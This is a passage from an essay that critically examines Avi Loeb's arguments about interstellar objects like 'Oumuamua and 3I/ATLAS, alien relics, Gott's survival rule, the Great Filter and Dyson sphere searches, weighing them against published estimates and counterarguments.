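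The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form (*R*) by the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, and the fractions of those on which life, intelligence and detectable signals appear. The last factor, *L*, is how long a civilisation keeps transmitting. Loeb says the equation does not apply to relics, which can outlast their makers. He would estimate the chance of finding a relic from the number per unit volume of space, just as one would estimate the chance of finding a plastic bottle on a beach from the number per unit area.

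Astronomers can do this count for objects like 'Oumuamua. *Constraining 1I/'Oumuamua-like objects's size distribution with older, current and future surveys* (Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes, 2026) uses an estimate that Pan-STARRS searched about 0.3 cubic astronomical units (AU, Earth's distance from the Sun) in a typical 80 days. At that rate, it would have searched about 9.2 cubic AU over 6.75 years, and one detection in that volume means about 0.1 objects per cubic AU. At any moment, about 0.4 of them should therefore be closer to the Sun than Earth is.

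Published estimates of the density run from 0.08 to 0.2, but they are all based on the same object. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one detection is compatible with a true average of 0.025 to 5.6 detections, so the density could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.6.

The count also includes every object that resembles 'Oumuamua, whether natural or artificial. To get the number of relics, we have to multiply it by the fraction that are artificial, which nobody knows. Estimating that fraction brings back most of the Drake equation's difficult factors, since somebody must have evolved to build the relics. Loeb is right that the lifetime of the equipment replaces the lifetime of the transmitter, and that this could make relics much easier to find than signals, but he still has to guess how common technological species are.

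Bialy and Loeb used a higher estimate, 2 × 10¹⁵ objects per cubic parsec, or about 0.23 per cubic astronomical unit. They say this amounts to about 10¹⁵ objects per star if the objects drift at random. The figure would be closer to 10¹⁶ at the density of stars near the Sun, roughly one per ten cubic parsecs. Even this is conceivable for natural debris. If each object weighed 64,000 tonnes, like the icy slab described earlier, 10¹⁵ of them would weigh a little less than the Moon. However, Bialy and Loeb note that the number is between 100 and 100 million times what earlier models predicted.

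If the objects are artefacts, the number required is very hard to believe. Every star, including those with no inhabitants, would have had to supply one sail about every five minutes for ten billion years. By comparison, humanity has sent five probes on paths out of the solar system.

Bialy and Loeb therefore offered what they called a more exotic alternative, that somebody aimed 'Oumuamua at the inner solar system. A single targeted probe would not require a vast population of similar objects. But this explanation undermines Loeb's plan for testing the idea. He told Perry that more such objects must be out there, because the few years in which astronomers found the first one were probably typical. That reasoning works for objects that drift at random, but one aimed probe gives no reason to expect another. A targeted probe also fits badly with his picture of a buoy at rest among the stars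 that the Sun happened to run into, unless somebody put the buoy in the Sun's path on purpose.

### What the Rubin Observatory should find

Loeb told Perry that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory could find an object like 'Oumuamua every month, which would be 120 in its ten-year survey. Most recent forecasts are lower. Dorsey and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Rubin would find between 6 and 51 interstellar objects of all kinds in ten years. Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes forecast 0.2 to 100 a year for dark, comet-free bodies at least 10 metres across. They expect only 0.2 to 2 a year to be at least as big as 'Oumuamua, which they take to be 200 metres across.

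The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how quickly the objects become more common as they get smaller. Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes assume that the number with diameter *D* is proportional to *D*⁻*q*. If *q* is 3, there are 400 times as many bodies above 10 metres as above 200 metres, and if *q* is 4, 8,000 times as many. Dorsey and colleagues got lower numbers partly because they modelled the survey in more detail, including the way fast objects smear into faint streaks. The smearing matters for objects like 'Oumuamua, which was crossing 6.6 degrees of sky a day when astronomers found it, about 14 times as fast as either of the two interstellar objects found later, according to *Sky-Plane Velocity Distributions of Interstellar Objects and Implications for Their Detection* (Walker and Seligman, 2026).

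The survey officially began in late June 2026. Four months later, Lapointe (2026) reported in *Rubin Observatory Spots Possible Dwarf Planet Beyond Pluto* that the telescope had found a possible dwarf planet roughly 1,000 kilometres across, in data from before the official start. The telescope has not yet found a confirmed interstellar object. On 2 November, Villellas (2026) counted only three found by any telescope in *Objeto interestelar*: 'Oumuamua, 2I/Borisov and 3I/ATLAS.

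At one a month, the survey should have found about four by then, and the chance of finding none would have been about 2 per cent. This is only weak evidence against Loeb's forecast, because a new survey is unlikely to work at full efficiency from its first night. A rate of one or two a year would easily fit the result.

There has been one false alarm. In June 2026, *Potential Interstellar Visitor Found in April-May 2026 LSST Data*, by the independent researcher Valdano (2026), announced a candidate based on nine detections over three nights. The fitted orbit had the object entering the solar system at about 148 kilometres per second, which would have made it the fastest ever seen there. Ari Heinze, who works on Rubin's solar system team and wrote the software Valdano had used, replied that the object was almost certainly not real. His team had found hundreds of equally good "interstellar"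 orbits, most or all of which had to be chance combinations of unrelated detections. A real discovery would need at least four nights of data, and probably five. Valdano withdrew the claim.

Heinze explained that individually very improbable coincidences become common in a catalogue this large. The same caution applies to multiplying the odds of anomalies that somebody noticed afterwards.

Another problem with Loeb's proposal to photograph the next odd object is that it assumes about a year's warning. An object that shines only by reflected sunlight fades quickly with distance, because the light spreads out on its way from the Sun and again on its way to Earth. Rubin could see 'Oumuamua only out to a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun, given the size and darkness that Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes assume. From there, 'Oumuamua would reach Earth's distance from the Sun in less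 than two months. A camera could probably reach it in time only if the spacecraft carrying it was already waiting in space.

### Two comets

The second interstellar object, 2I/Borisov, looked like an ordinary comet when the amateur astronomer Gennady Borisov discovered it in 2019. People asked Loeb whether this convinced him that 'Oumuamua was natural too. He replied that if you find a plastic bottle on a beach and then only rocks, the bottle is still not a rock. He is right that one comet cannot settle what a different object was. But the comparison assumes the point in dispute by likening 'Oumuamua to something we already know is manufactured.

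Borisov does weaken another of Loeb's arguments. He had said that if 'Oumuamua was an exotic iceberg, most interstellar objects must come from places quite unlike the solar system, because it was the first one found. Two of the three now known are comets, though comets may not be the majority, since their gas and dust make them visible from much further away. Albornoz-Montenegro and Fuentes calculate that if 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS belong to the same population, bare bodies outnumber comets, the opposite of what theories of planet formation predict.

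3I/ATLAS, which a survey telescope in Chile discovered on 1 July 2025, is the best test so far of how Loeb applies his method. Within weeks he asked whether it might be alien technology. With Hibberd and Crowl, he pointed out that its path lay close to the plane of the planets' orbits and took it unusually near Venus, Mars and Jupiter, though they accepted that it was most likely a comet.

The observations since then point strongly to a comet. Astronomers saw gas and dust around 3I/ATLAS almost immediately. The James Webb Space Telescope later collected 71 minutes of data on its chemistry, according to 张 (2026) in *第三位“星际来客”确认为迄今发现最古老彗星*. The comet contained about 30 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as comets from the solar system, and very little carbon-13. The deuterium suggests that it formed at around −243 °C. Carbon-13 builds up in the galaxy as generations of stars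 live and die, so the shortage suggests that the comet formed early, 10 to 12 billion years ago. Cooper (2026) reported in *More clues surface about the origins of interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS* that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile support Webb's.

Radio astronomers also listened for artificial signals and found none, according to *Interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS is not an alien spacecraft* (Wall, 2026). By Loeb's reasoning, this is weaker evidence against an alien origin than the chemistry, because a relic whose makers are dead might well send no signals.

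In 2021, Loeb told Perry that the next object worth testing would have no cometary tail and would show an extra push away from the Sun. 3I/ATLAS fails the first condition because it has a tail. If a missing tail suggests technology in one object, and an object with a tail can still be technology because its path is odd, then almost any interstellar object could qualify and the hypothesis predicts very little.

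Loeb still argues that 3I/ATLAS and other interstellar objects may hint at alien technology, according to ponder's *Does Avi Loeb, Head of the White House’s New UFO Council*. IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) reports that NASA dismisses claims that 3I/ATLAS is a probe. The White House has chosen Loeb to lead a scientific advisory council on UFOs, as CBS News' *White House UFO council will be led by Harvard professor* reported on 1 July 2026. The appointment gives him official backing that he lacked when he spoke to Perry, but it does not by itself provide the waiting spacecraft that his plan for interstellar objects requires.

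## What does the lack of visible aliens imply for human survival?

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) argues that we should worry because astronomers can explain the sky so well as the work of lifeless physical processes. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few adventurous individuals are enough to settle a new one. If humanity lasts, some of its descendants will probably try to settle other planets and then other stars. Hanson thinks they have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to spread across the galaxy within a million years. They would compete for matter and energy, and the results should be visible from far away, such as stars dimmed by solar collectors. Nobody has seen anything like this, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a spreading civilisation must be extremely improbable.

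Hanson lists nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, animals with big brains and tools, our present stage, and space settlement. If the improbable step was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it and is rare. If the improbable step lies between the present and space settlement, humanity will almost certainly fail at it too.

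In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry suggests several filters, starting with the birth of the universe, the stars that made the heavier elements, and planets at the right temperature. Loeb uses the term more narrowly, for the short time a civilisation is alive and can be heard. If civilisations transmitted for 300 years and then died, that would explain the lack of radio signals. Hanson's filter also has to explain why none of them spread through space before dying.

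Life may have appeared within half a billion years of Earth cooling, but Hanson shows that this doesn't mean the early steps were easy. Imagine having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average. Every species that can ask how hard the steps were has likewise completed them in time, so it can't tell how hard the hard steps were from how long they took. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) also concludes that life's early start on Earth does not rule out its being very rare.

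A filter in our future would have to stop nearly every civilisation that reached our stage. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) points out that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. So is a collapse that sets a civilisation back a few thousand years, since some planets are billions of years older than Earth and would have allowed ample time to recover. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. He lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals as one possibility, although an AI that outlived its makers could itself spread through space, which would leave the lack of visible aliens unexplained.

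### Loeb's few centuries

Loeb's case for self-destruction as the filter starts from an answer he gave Harvard alumni who asked how long our civilisation would survive. He compared it to a person's life, in which a randomly chosen day is tens of thousands of times more likely to fall in adulthood than to be the first day. Humanity has had advanced technology for about a century. If this phase were going to last millions of years, we would be living at its very beginning, which is unlikely, so he concludes that we probably have only a few centuries left.

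In Scientific American's *How Much Time Does Humanity Have Left?*, Loeb credits the idea to the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who published a rule for such predictions in 1993. Suppose something has lasted *t* years, and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifetime. The chance that we are in the first tenth of that lifetime is then one in ten, and so on for any other fraction. If it lasts at least another *T* years, the first *t* years make up at most *t*/(*t* + *T*) of the total, so

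chance of lasting at least *T* more years = *t*/(*t* + *T*).

Gott also applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, which he took to be 200,000 years old. According to Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, he got a 95 per cent chance that we will die out between 5,100 and 7.8 million years from now. The starting point makes a large difference:

| Chance of lasting at least another | 100 years | 300 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
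|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological civilisation (100 years old) | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| *Homo sapiens* (200,000 years old) | 99.95% | 99.85% | 95% | 17% |

Both rows could be right if technology can collapse while people survive, but then Loeb's argument does not predict extinction. If he means that technology will kill everybody, the rows' estimates of our chances of lasting a million years differ by a factor of more than 1,600, and we can't use the rule to choose between them. The rule also doesn't specify what would kill us. Loeb adds the idea of self-destruction himself, based on how people are handling climate change and other dangers.

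Caves has a more basic objection. Before learning something's age, we usually have some idea of how long such things last. Learning the age rules out any shorter lifetime, but gives no reason to change the relative odds of the longer ones. This reasoning leads to Gott's rule only if the initial odds fall off as one over the square of the lifetime, which amounts to having no idea of a typical lifespan. To test Gott's confidence, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50 per cent chance of living that long. Gott refused the bet, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

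Gott, in *Space Longevity*, defends the rule by citing the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. His predictions of how long they would stay in office, made with 95 per cent confidence, were correct in 94.55 per cent of cases, with one case still undecided. Caves accepts that the rule works across a whole group chosen without regard to age, but denies that it therefore works for one member whose age we know.

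Gott's rule is better suited to civilisations than to dogs, because nobody knows how long civilisations typically last. We do know how long people live, so Loeb's comparison with a human life is misleading. The rule would give a one-day-old baby a 50 per cent chance of dying within the next day.

Philosophers also dispute whether we should treat our place in history as a random draw. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes another version of the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births instead of the date. If *N* people will ever live, each place has a probability of 1/*N*, so an early place favours a small total. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects that no physical process assigned us our places, so we may reason as if one had, but nothing obliges us to. Others reply that any particular person is more likely to exist if the population is larger,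 which raises the estimated total again. Brewer and colleagues note that this principle is also problematic because it strongly favours any theory that fills the universe with people.

They also give an example of how little we may learn from one person's position. Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. If she starts with no idea of the relative populations of Wales and the United States, she should think it 75 per cent likely that Wales has more people. Her reasoning is sound, but any almanac would show that her conclusion is wrong. In the same way, information about weapons, diseases and politics should count for much more than the fact that our technology is a century old.

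Loeb calls his forecast a risk assessment, and says that people who recognise a danger can change their behaviour and become a statistical outlier. In Scientific American he adds that settling other worlds would protect humanity from a disaster on one planet. His point about changing behaviour is a good answer to Gott's rule, but a weaker one to the Great Filter. If nearly every civilisation fails at our stage, many of them presumably saw the danger and tried to avoid it too, so humanity would need some advantage that they lacked.

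### Dyson spheres and smaller signs

Perry asks why nobody sees galaxies half darkened by Dyson spheres. He expects advanced civilisations to want enormous amounts of computation, because he thinks all value lies in conscious experience and computation may be involved in producing it. Tiny self-copying machines could build the spheres over billions of years. Loeb replies that a star is just an inconvenient nuclear reactor held together by gravity. An artificial reactor can travel with its owner and doesn't need a giant structure around it, so he expects many small craft instead.

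A portable reactor is better for a traveller than a Dyson sphere, but it needs fuel, and most of the hydrogen in a planetary system is in its star. Loeb's argument explains why many civilisations might not build Dyson spheres, but Hanson's argument holds if even a few would.

The searches so far support Loeb's view that such structures are rare. A Dyson sphere would absorb starlight, warm up and give off infrared light. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for excess infrared light among about five million stars and picked out seven candidates, all small red stars. The excess made up roughly 7 to 17 per cent of each star's total light. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, published the same month, reported radio sources close to three of the candidates, which suggested that distant galaxies lay behind those stars.

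The James Webb Space Telescope then observed two of the candidates without radio sources. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The earlier infrared telescope could not separate objects less than about six arcseconds apart, so its measurements of the stars included the galaxies' light. For most of the seven candidates, small shifts in the position of the infrared light suggest that it comes from background objects.

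*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Such searches are much worse at detecting partial Dyson spheres, because dust around young stars produces the same kind of infrared excess.

Loeb has proposed ways to find the smaller signs he prefers. With a student, he calculated that the Webb telescope could set useful limits on artificial light on the night side of Proxima b, a planet of the nearest star. He also suggests looking for the distinctive way solar panels reflect light, or for flashes from a beam that pushes cargo between two planets on light sails. Flashes that came when both planets lined up with Earth would be hard to explain naturally.

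### Probes that copy themselves

Loeb also thinks a civilisation could fill space with equipment by sending out machines that build copies of themselves. Bostrom calculates that such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in about twenty million years at a hundredth. If their number doubled at each stop, it would take only 37 doublings to produce one for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars.

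Self-copying probes could go on spreading after their makers died. This makes the lack of visible aliens harder to explain, especially for Loeb, who argues that most civilisations are short-lived. Self-destruction can be Hanson's filter only if it nearly always happens before a civilisation launches such probes. Bostrom estimates that humanity might build them within decades, centuries or millennia.

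Loeb can answer that the probes are here and we haven't noticed them. Our telescopes would spot a craft the size of a football field only if it came closer to the Sun than Earth is. That is a good reply if there are only a few quiet probes. But probes that keep copying themselves need raw material, and Hanson argues that we would notice if they had used up most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth. That might be true, but a single exception could fill the galaxy.

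### Would a relic be good news?

Loeb hopes that finding the remains of dead civilisations would frighten humanity into behaving better. In *Q&A with Avi Loeb* (2021), he says we might then "get our act together and avoid a similar fate". He would also use relics to estimate our chances of survival from the lifespans of many civilisations, much as physicists use records of many radioactive atoms to estimate when a similar atom will decay.

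One relic would not provide such a record. It would show that somebody launched something, but not necessarily when or why they died. Even a large collection would be biased, because civilisations that lasted longer would have had more time to launch things.

Bostrom hopes that space probes find no life, not even fossil bacteria on Mars. If life arose independently on two planets in one solar system, its origin must be fairly easy, so the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us. More complex fossils would make more of the early steps less likely to be the filter. An alien relic would be worse news than a fossil, since its makers must have passed every step that humanity has. Hanson (2021) makes an exception in his title, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, for a civilisation large enough to see across space, which would prove that someone had passed the filter.

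These views are compatible, because a relic could lower our estimate of humanity's chances of survival and still help people improve those chances, especially if it showed what had killed its makers. Hanson himself calls evidence of aliens bad but valuable news.

Sandberg and colleagues question whether the silence needs explaining. In their example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and practically no chance of having none. But if each factor varies across its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several low values together make the product tiny.

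They then do the same for the Drake equation, with ranges based on current science. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone. Taking the silence into account raises that chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on which evidence they count. The highest figure assumes that any settlers would have had time to reach us.

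The silence also changes Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of some factors much more than others. It lowers their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but reduces the expected lifetime of a civilisation by about half at most. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, so its estimate has the most room to change. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

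This is the best reply to Loeb's pessimism, though it depends on how little we know about the past steps. They say that the conclusion could change if that uncertainty shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding a relic could reduce it that much, by showing that technological life had arisen at least twice. The lack of visible aliens is therefore no great cause for alarm now, but it would be if we found a relic and still saw no large civilisations. The reply also does not show that humanity is safe, because life could be rare and technology could still be dangerous.

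### Loeb's advice

Loeb favors listening before broadcasting because a sensible person keeps quiet in a wilderness that might contain predators. In *When Will We Hear from Extraterrestrials?* (2021), he complains that we have been "carelessly leaking radio waves into space for 126 years". The signals have already passed roughly 12,000 stars within a hundred light years. But Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that ordinary leakage is detectable only to about 60 light years, while a deliberate message like the one sent from the Arecibo telescope might be detectable to between 100 and 4,800. Caution therefore matters most for deliberate broadcasts, which are also the easiest to stop.

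If contact happens, Loeb wants humanity to "speak in one voice". In the second Future of Life Institute interview, he proposes an international organisation, perhaps under the United Nations, in which physicists would study the objects and policymakers would decide how to respond. One country acting alone could endanger everyone. He cites the Trojan horse as a reason for suspicion, but adds that nations have gained more from trade than from war, so intelligent visitors might prefer to deal with us. Perry doubts that defence would be possible, since humanity could not hold off even its own descendants from 50 years from now. That makes it more important to avoid provoking anyone, but Loeb doesn't explain how the organisation would stop a government or private group from replying first.

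Loeb's proposal for a standing scientific body on global catastrophes is easier to justify, because the body would be useful even if there are no aliens. He says the West was unprepared for COVID-19 partly because the last pandemic of that size was a century earlier and nobody in politics remembered it. A solar storm like the one in the mid-nineteenth century would now cost trillions of dollars by damaging power grids and satellites.

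Solar storms and asteroids deserve preparation, but they are poor candidates for the Great Filter because they would not destroy nearly every civilisation. Shortly before this part of the conversation, Perry named AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as existential risks of this century. Loeb answered with a general call for cooperation and did not discuss how to control any of them. If the filter lies ahead, the body should focus first on dangerous technologies like these.

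Loeb argues that survival should be the test of a moral code because things that disappear lose their value. Perry points out that a simulation can show which rules last longest, but choosing longevity as the test is already a moral judgement. Perry also objects that a long future could be a bad one. Loeb answers that some people will be happy in any population, since a person can be content in a barn and miserable in a mansion.

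That does not answer the objection, because two equally long futures can differ enormously in how many people are happy and how deeply the others suffer. Bostrom counts a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, yet such a regime might do very well on Loeb's test. Crocodiles, one of Loeb's own examples, might also do well. He remarks that the civilisations most likely to last may be the dumber ones, and that crocodiles, which will never build an atomic weapon, might survive for billions of years.
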